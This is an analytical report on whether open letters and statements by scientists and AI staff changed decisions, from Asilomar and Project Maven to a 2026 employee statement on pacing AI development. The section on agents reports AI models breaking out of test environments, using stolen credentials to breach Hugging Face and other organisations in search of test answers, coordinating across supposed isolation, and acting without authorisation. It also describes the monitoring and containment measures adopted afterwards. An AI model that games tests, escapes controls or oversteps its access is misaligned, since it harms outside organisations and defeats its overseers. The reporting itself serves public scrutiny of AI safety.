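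Of the 240 safety entries, 135 (56%) were empty. The share was 66% for agents that automate office work, 60% for agents that operate a browser, and 44% for chat products with tools. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information on testing by outsiders. Customers and regulators cannot tell from an empty entry whether a company ran tests.

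Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper gives the number as two, but all the other counts are four. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents, including these four, operated at the highest levels of autonomy, so nine of those 13 had no such document. Tests of the underlying model are a poor substitute. GPT-4 could not send a tweet until AutoGPT gave it a command for doing so, and a test of GPT-4 alone would have missed any problems that resulted.

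OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported the most about safety, and they also scored highest on the White House commitments. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety entries. The Chinese company Moonshot AI and the start-up Manus each had information in one.

The Index also covers control over agents while they run. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, works by itself once a user gives it a task, without the approval steps that OpenAI built into ChatGPT agent. Developers of 20 of the 30 agents describe a way to pause or stop them. For four other autonomous agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to do so.

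## Letters that were followed by a changed decision

After each of five open letters published between 1974 and 2025, the people in charge did at least part of what the signers wanted, in one case within hours. There is no public evidence that any of the three best-known statements, which are not among these five, stopped a training run, a release or an agent.

Most of these signers could withhold something the other side needed, such as their work or cooperation. In the most recent case, the signers had no such leverage, but they wrote to two officials who did. A decision that follows a letter can still have other causes, so the same four questions apply to these cases as to the mass statements.

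### Biologists who put off their own experiments

By the early 1970s, biochemists could join DNA from different species to make what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University was doing this with genes from a tumour virus. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the new DNA might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg held off on the work because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

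Others carried on, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had given *E. coli* a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline. They used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own. Time's *Doomsday* recounts that scientists were soon requesting plasmids for the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg said he was "really shocked".

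On 26 July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The delay was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or could stop the new DNA from spreading. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

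The 11 signers included Cohen, Boyer and others among the people best able to do these experiments, so signing limited their own research. Berg and colleagues admitted that scientists would have to postpone or even abandon worthwhile work because of a danger nobody had demonstrated. If the requests for plasmids were going to Cohen's laboratory, as seems likely, the signers could also refuse to supply the material others needed.

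Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of them agreed that the work could resume under strict rules, and the NIH issued guidelines in July 1976. These assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. A P1 laboratory only had to follow standard practice, while a P4 laboratory needed precautions such as airlocks and exit showers. EK2 required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

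Berg had already stopped, but other laboratories were preparing the experiments he had given up, and without the letter some of them would probably have gone ahead. The NIH funded the vast majority of this research and could cut off anyone who broke its rules, which helps explain why scientists followed the guidelines, but in 1974 there were no guidelines yet. Scientists also had reason to fear legislation, and *Pathogen Security* credits them with avoiding restrictive laws by acting first. Perhaps most importantly, the people doing the experiments would have been the first to fall ill, which gave them a selfish reason for caution.

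They also had little to sell. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the participants' published statement, notes that the new techniques had no practical application yet. But Stanford applied for a patent on the basic methods in November 1974, during the moratorium. Boyer's efforts to commercialise them led to the founding of Genentech in 1976, so a letter sent three years later would have had to persuade investors as well as professors.

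The moratorium ended when the signers had intended, and the rules that replaced it loosened as evidence came in. In December 1978 the NIH revised its guidelines and suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. By then, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, and sceptics could fairly say this proved them right, though nobody could have known it in 1974. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that Francis Black of Yale had warned at a 1973 meeting that safety precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer, but the pause lasted only about seven months.

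### Google's staff and Project Maven

In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, in which the US Department of Defense used AI to analyse drone footage. The next month, about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020). They wanted Google to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war. A few employees resigned over the project. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles, including a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

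The staff got most of what they asked for in about two months, although Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it. In October the company also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud computing contract.

Belfield attributes such victories to bargaining power, which depends on how much each side would lose if they failed to agree. Google would have lost a lot, because it needed highly skilled people to keep its products running and could not easily replace them. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, which Google owned, said in 2019, "There aren't enough researchers to go around." Employees who left could find well-paid work elsewhere. Managers also had reason to take the threat of resignations seriously. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers.

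The staff also had weaknesses, since few belonged to a union and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. But Google and the Pentagon seem to have assumed that only their own consent mattered. Belfield compares the employees to a veto player, someone whose agreement is necessary for any change, because Google could not do the work without willing staff.

The main rival explanation is bad publicity. Google depends on the goodwill of ordinary users far more than a specialist military contractor does, so enough critical headlines might have led it to drop Maven even if no employee had objected. The two causes are hard to separate because the letter produced many of the headlines. Still, as far as is publicly known, the contract itself did not change between March and June, and Google had been willing to do the work until its staff and the public found out about it.

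Within months of this victory, Google's staff were signing another letter, against a secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine. Two employees wrote that relying on individuals to oppose one project after another amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles, and a year later some of its employees were again asking it to resist military demands, together with OpenAI's staff. Belfield warned in 2020 that employees could lose bargaining power if universities trained enough new people to meet demand. Nobody has shown that this is why Google dropped the pledge, but the company had made it under pressure and could withdraw it once the pressure had gone.

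### The boycott of KAIST

In the same month as the Maven letter, AI researchers threatened to boycott KAIST, South Korea's leading research university. KAIST had opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems in February 2018, and Korean newspapers reported that the centre would develop autonomous weapons. According to Discover's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, Toby Walsh, a professor at the University of New South Wales, asked KAIST for assurances and waited two weeks without getting them. He then proposed the boycott.

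Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018) announced a boycott of KAIST in *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*. They would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it until the president gave an assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The 56 signers came from 30 countries and included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

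KAIST responded within hours of the boycott letter's release on 4 April, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, said that KAIST did not intend to develop "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots" and promised that it would do no research on autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. The signers called off the boycott on 9 April (Conn, 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*). KAIST gave up very little by making these assurances, whereas a boycott by some of the best-known people in AI could have hurt all of its roughly 60 professors in the field, including those with no connection to weapons.

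But KAIST may never have planned such weapons. It vehemently denied any such intention when a journalist contacted it, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off*. If the denial was true, the newspapers had exaggerated and the university gave up nothing. Altman's statements in 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 were similar, because it is easy to promise not to do something you were not going to do anyway.

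The boycott clearly changed what KAIST said in public, since Walsh's private request had failed to get an assurance, but whether it changed what anyone built is much less clear. KAIST did not offer to close the centre or let outsiders inspect it, so the headline in Discover, that the threat had "terminated" a killer-robot project, overstated the result. Walsh was broadly satisfied but told CNN he still had "a few question marks", according to Fortune (2018).

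### OpenAI's staff threaten to leave

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and director, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. Three days later, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed it too. The directors agreed to Altman's return within two days of the letter, and most of them left the board.

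No other signers in these cases had more leverage than OpenAI's staff. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they could leave without giving up their careers, and OpenAI would have been left with its models and about 70 people. The board could find a new chief executive, but it had no way to replace nine-tenths of a frontier lab's workforce. The share of staff who signed mattered more than the number, because the directors could have let the signers go if there had been only 70.

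Investors also pressed the board to bring Altman back, including Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and built the supercomputers that trained its models. They might have succeeded without the letter, although probably not so quickly. But their threats depended partly on the staff, because Microsoft could only hope to rebuild OpenAI inside its own company if OpenAI's employees were willing to move.

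The employees' motives remain in dispute. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations alleged that the staff had wanted to protect their financial stakes in the company. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) calls this claim "outrageous" and says there is no reason to doubt that the support for Altman was genuine. An employee could easily have had both motives, since people often like a chief executive who increases their wealth. The motives hardly affect how well the threat worked, because the directors would have lost the same people either way.

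Some people had defended Altman's removal on safety grounds, though the board had not given safety as its reason. OpenAI was a charity that controlled a company, and its directors had a legal duty to ensure that advanced AI benefited humanity, even at the investors' expense. Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that this structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission. The board's defenders argued that if the directors no longer trusted him, they were right to remove him before the company's models became more dangerous. On this view, the most effective letter by AI researchers weakened one of the few bodies that could stop OpenAI's executives.

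Leverage makes a demand more likely to succeed whether or not the demand is a good one, and that is true even if the board was wrong. The same threat could have forced OpenAI to postpone a model, but its staff have never publicly made it for that purpose.

Altman still runs OpenAI. The company also added five independent directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. The episode also reportedly made investors unwilling to accept control by a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive so suddenly, and in 2024 the company began planning to remove that control, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*.

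### The appeal to two attorneys general

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The corporation would run OpenAI's operations, and the nonprofit would keep some shares and do charitable work in fields such as health and education.

On 17 April 2025, more than 30 people wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring. The signatories included nine former OpenAI employees, as well as Hinton, Russell and Margaret Mitchell (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The group sent the letter to OpenAI's board on 22 April, as NBC DFW reports, and published it the next day.

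In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), the signers demanded that the attorneys general keep the nonprofit in control of OpenAI and make OpenAI explain how its planned restructuring would serve its charitable purpose. They argued that money could not compensate the nonprofit for losing control of one of the world's leading AI companies, because OpenAI's purpose was to make sure that AGI went well for humanity, not necessarily to build it.

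OpenAI needed the cooperation of the two attorneys general who supervise charities in the state where it has its assets and the state where it is incorporated. It did not need Hinton's cooperation, and the former employees could not go on strike. Goldman reports that the plan required the attorneys general's approval, and that OpenAI had to complete it by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion investment. A long enough delay would have been very expensive for the company, so the officials did not have to win a lawsuit to put pressure on it.

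On 5 May, 18 days after the date of the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI (2025) said it had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general. This is better evidence than any of the three mass statements produced, because the company publicly credited outsiders with changing its plan. It did not name this letter, however, and several other groups could claim the credit:

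- A coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had petitioned the state's attorney general on 9 April.
- Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over the same issue, and 12 former employees had asked the court to hear their views.
- The attorneys general had their own legal duties and were already in discussions with the company.

According to Goldman, the nonprofits' petition had focused on getting a fair price for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI's concession was about control, which is closer to what the April letter asked for. The letter probably helped, but the attorneys general might well have insisted on something similar without it.

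The signers were still not satisfied. In another letter in May, Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out that a shareholder with voting control usually has much less power than a manager. The nonprofit might be able to appoint the new company's directors, but they would still have to weigh the mission against profit. If one of them delayed a profitable model, shareholders could complain that she had neglected their interests. Under Delaware law, only large shareholders could sue over a failure to pursue the public benefit.

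The attorneys general then spent months negotiating, and OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October with 20 conditions attached. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the earlier versions:

| Safeguard | Before | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
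| The nonprofit has control | Yes, including management | No | It appoints directors and must approve safety and security decisions |
| Most directors are independent | Yes | No requirement | Yes |
| The nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI | Yes | No by default | Yes, but the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
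| The nonprofit receives all profits above a cap | Yes | No | No, but it owns 26% of the company and may receive more shares |

One of these terms lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee stop OpenAI from releasing a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The attorneys general can intervene if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duties. None of the mass statements gave anyone outside a lab's management a legal power like this.

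The nonprofit's oversight could still prove weak in practice. All but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, so directors who blocked a release for the nonprofit would be delaying their own company's product. The extra shares create another conflict, because the nonprofit gets them only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this rewards speed when the public might need caution. It still describes the result as a substantial improvement on the original plan, though contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

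### What the mass statements lacked

| Letter | Signers | What they or the officials could withhold | Time until the first change | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists, 1974 | 11 | Their own experiments, and probably plasmids | Almost none; guidelines took two years | Until the evidence suggested little danger |
| Google staff, 2018 | About 3,000 | Skilled work | About two months | The weapons pledge was gone by 2025 |
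| KAIST boycott, 2018 | 56 | Visits and joint research | Hours | Nobody outside could check |
| OpenAI staff, 2023 | Over 700 | Nearly all the company's workforce | Less than two days | Yes |
| Letter to attorneys general, 2025 | Over 30 | Legal approval | 18 days | Partly, in binding terms |

These five letters had about 3,800 signatures in total, roughly an eighth as many as the pause letter. Their signers were not all more famous than the pause letter's. Bengio signed both the KAIST letter and the pause letter, but only the KAIST signers said what they would do if the addressee refused.

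The professors who signed the pause letter could have threatened not to collaborate with any lab that trained a model larger than GPT-4, or recommend their students for jobs there. This would have made the letter far stronger, though perhaps still not strong enough. As a university, KAIST depended on its standing among other academics, but Google and OpenAI could pay students enough to ignore their professors' advice. The professors would also have lost research funding and friends by making the threat, so many of them would surely not have signed.

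Leverage is only part of the explanation, because the demands were also easier to meet. Google, KAIST and OpenAI's board could each act without waiting for a competitor, and none had to fall behind in building more capable AI. Google lost a contract, KAIST made a promise, and OpenAI's investors welcomed Altman's return. The attorneys general restricted how OpenAI could organise itself but did not tell it to train more slowly. We therefore can't tell from these cases how much leverage it would take to make a lab stop a large training run, when stopping could cost it billions of dollars and let competitors overtake it.

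The biologists come closest to what the Future of Life Institute wanted in 2023, since they persuaded a whole field to stop a specific kind of research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases that seem somewhat similar to AI development. It concludes that self-governance efforts are more likely in a small field, when the risks are prominent and the government may step in. Frontier AI in 2023 was an even smaller field than recombinant DNA research, since only a few companies could train a model beyond GPT-4, but the more important difference is that the biologists were pausing their own work.

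### Why five successes are not a success rate

This section covers only letters that were followed by a changed decision, so it can show how a letter might work but not how often letters do. Five successes out of ten letters backed by comparable leverage would be an impressive record, but five out of 500 would mean that 99% failed. The success rate matters to an employee deciding whether to risk a career on the next letter.

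Some employees with leverage did not get such quick results from their letters. In June 2018, the month Google gave up Maven, tech workers published open letters against their companies' work with US immigration agencies. Belfield lists letters from staff at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce, and describes this campaign as less clearly successful than the one at Google. These employees also had scarce skills and employers who worried about their reputations, so leverage was evidently not enough by itself.

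A fair test would start with a list of letters chosen without regard to what happened afterwards. Researchers would record what the signers could withhold and how much the company would have to give up to meet the demand, and only then look up the result. They could compare a small demand backed by a threat with an equally small one made without a threat. The five cases do not allow this comparison.

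Even a complete list of open letters would miss some of the effect of leverage, because researchers don't need to publish a letter when a private threat works. Walsh wrote to KAIST before he organised a boycott, and would have had no reason to publish anything if the university had answered him. Published letters may therefore over-represent cases in which the people in charge had already refused.

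## The July 2026 statement by AI company employees, and the training pauses around it

Employees of frontier labs have more leverage than most signers of open letters. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the speed of AI development. By the end of August, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that they had paused some training. Some people in the industry credited the statement, but both companies gave other reasons, and OpenAI had begun restricting its models about a week before the statement appeared.

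### The ability to slow down

The statement's signers write that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, meaning that AI systems would do much of the work of designing and training their successors. They warn that progress might then speed up until nobody could understand or control the results. They say the world may need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

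The signers do not ask anyone to slow down now. The US government could do what they ask just by funding research into how one country could check the size of another's training runs. Some reporters got this wrong. Gold, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote for CNN that the signers had urged the government to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, correctly reported that they wanted the option of slowing down later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

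The drafters seem to have worded the statement to suit as many signers as possible. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that they used "pacing" where earlier campaigns had said "pause" or "shutdown", did not spell out how bad the dangers might be, and separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one. An employee who thought a slowdown premature, or who doubted that AI could kill everyone, could still sign, which makes the impressive number of signatures hard to interpret.

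### Who signed and what they wanted

Stan counted 1,134 signatures on the day of publication, and thezvi counted 1,224 the next day. Simon Willison's count of 1,324 came soon afterwards. thezvi also reprints a breakdown by Andrew Trask from the first evening, which compares the signatures with the number of employees LinkedIn showed for each company:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
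|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About one in thirty OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which contains no threat, while about nine in ten threatened to leave in November 2023. According to thezvi, many Meta employees also signed, but xAI was notably absent.

The signers included unusually senior people. Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, also signed.

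The signers didn't have to agree on much, as their comments show. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had also signed the superintelligence statement, wrote that the world must "coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

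Dean Ball, who had criticized the superintelligence statement and had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures by July 2026, was perhaps the most surprising signer. He did not know whether anyone would ever need to slow AI down, but he thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for doing so. His earlier objection, that signers would dislike the details, could easily apply to this statement too, because Gao and Sawyer would probably not support the same plan.

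### What the agents had done

OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two weeks before the statement. The test they were taking, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can exploit real flaws in software, and OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased research prototype. As The Decoder and Nolan describe it, the models:

1. found a previously unknown flaw in a cache proxy, a program that stores copies of downloaded files for other machines
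2. gained extra privileges and reached a machine with internet access
3. concluded that Hugging Face might host the answers to the test
4. used stolen credentials and further flaws to get into Hugging Face's production systems

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained it without help, several days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Axios names Modal Labs as another victim, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports four unnamed victims besides Hugging Face.

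METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated afterwards and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures deserve some caution. The three outside investigators had only six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

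Anthropic reported similar trouble on 30 July, disclosing that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic, the model kept working on the assumption that it was in a simulation even after it found evidence that it was on the live internet.

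### Which steps came first

A statement published on 28 July cannot have caused anything that a company did before that date, unless managers knew it was coming.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Before or after the statement? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security work | Before | Better security |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Before | Not a company decision |
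| About 20 July | OpenAI stops running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet | Before | The attack |
| 21 July | METR and Redwood Research begin a pilot review inside OpenAI | Before | To try out deep access for outsiders |
| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | | |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI pauses some RL training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run | Announced after, but may have begun before | The attack, and the cyber abilities of its next model, Astra |
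| Announced 31 August | Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks | Probably after | Its own models' incidents |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" and promises embedded evaluators; Altman promises to match this | After | AI is advancing too fast |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins a second pause | After | A research model reached the internet |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI shelves the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | After | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

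OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company imposed its first restrictions "immediately" after the attack. It gives no exact date for the two-week pause, but describes it in the past tense on 18 August, so the pause probably began by 4 August.

Altman's remarks suggest that the pause started earlier. According to Axios, he said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and he "later" told a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development. Gold dates the interview to 28 July. OpenAI had therefore probably stopped at least some training by the day the statement came out, though perhaps not all the training that the two-week pause covered.

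### Did the statement cause the pauses?

The best-known claim that the statement changed what the companies did comes from Roon, a popular commentator on X who signed it and is widely believed to work at OpenAI. "Pacing the frontier success story?" he wrote about the two companies' announcements. In the same post, he hoped that next time they would act before "any absurd loss of control events", so he evidently thought the incidents had mattered too.

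OpenAI attributed its August pause to the attack and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. It did not mention the statement. Anthropic also attributed its pause to its models' behaviour. Both companies had publicly endorsed the statement within hours, so they had little motive to hide any influence it had, though executives can leave out a real reason.

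Comparing the companies also points to the incidents as the cause. Nearly 200 people at Google signed, but as far as is publicly known, Google announced no pause in training that summer. None of the attacks Sanders's office cited in September was by Google's agents. Meta did not endorse the statement or comment on it to CNN, but one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems. It delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The companies that paused or delayed something were thus the ones that had had incidents. However, four companies are too few to prove much, and OpenAI and Anthropic also had the largest shares of signers.

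The incidents explain the statement itself less well. Nolan writes that they prompted it, and they must have helped it get signatures, but the text is about automated AI research and does not mention hacking. Automated AI research had worried Anthropic for some time. Axios reports that on 4 June, more than a month before the attack, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

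That, along with OpenAI's help with the wording, supports the view that leaders who already wanted a way to slow down used the statement to justify doing so. When OpenAI endorsed the statement, it spoke of "some point in the future", which committed it to nothing that summer. Employees may still have meant all of it, but because management helped write the statement, it is weak evidence that staff forced management to do anything.

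The statement's most plausible effect is on Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. In its 31 August announcement, Anthropic noted that senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter about pacing, and said it would soon explain how it planned to contribute. Twelve days later, Amodei published an essay whose title echoes the statement's. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else.

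No other mass statement described here is as directly linked to a frontier lab's later promise. But given its call in June, Anthropic might well have made the promise without the statement, and OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research begin their review a week before the statement. The statement probably made the promise easier to announce and more likely to be remembered. The pauses would very likely have happened without the statement.

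### How the pauses ended

OpenAI's August pause covered only RL training of the latest models intended for deployment. Fortune reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The company restarted its largest planned RL run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

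The safeguards may matter more than the two-week pause. OpenAI now isolates risky work more strictly from the internet and monitors all RL training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Before the attack, it had monitored only some of these runs. In the new system, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine what the model did and why. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

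OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. The company said the security work had also delayed its research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also revising its Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic built a similar tool, which automatically blocks actions that look like an attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

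Despite these measures, OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, when one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused other training and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found several ways out, including one through a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

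OpenAI said it fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this only on 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not tell whether OpenAI was training its best models. The 2023 pause letter had asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable", but OpenAI chose when to disclose information about this one.

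Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made much the same criticism of the August pauses. He told Nolan that they were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing. Adler made these criticisms even though he had reason to claim the pauses as a victory, since he co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*.

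Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also had little visible effect on competition. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) covered the decision on 28 September. By 19 November, about seven weeks later, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, and Google two new Gemini 4 models, Hydrogen and Neon, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in those weeks, in which case holding back the earlier model was the right decision and did the company little harm.

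The companies had strong financial reasons to keep any pause short. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and Anthropic did so on 19 November. Nolan says the two were competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers left for a better model. Axios adds that about 40% of the US stock market was tied to hopes for AI, and that American companies and officials feared losing the lead to China. A short pause after a public embarrassment suits a company in this position because it reassures investors and officials and delays work by only a few weeks.

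### What became of the embedded evaluators

Anthropic acted on its promise quickly. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

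Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may publicly object to a removal as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

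Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their evaluators, while a bank cannot choose its examiner. Reuters had reported that both companies first sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators still have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

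OpenAI moved more slowly and offered less. In September it set out the principles it wanted assessors to follow, including time for the company to fix problems before anyone published them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers, with a team of six (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
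- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Altman had promised employee-level access, and critics quickly pointed out that the assessors did not have it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had narrow assignments and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and OpenAI approves the contacts in advance. Mother Jones objects that an independent investigation would not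 give OpenAI so much control. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' own announcements confirm many of the limits the magazine describes.

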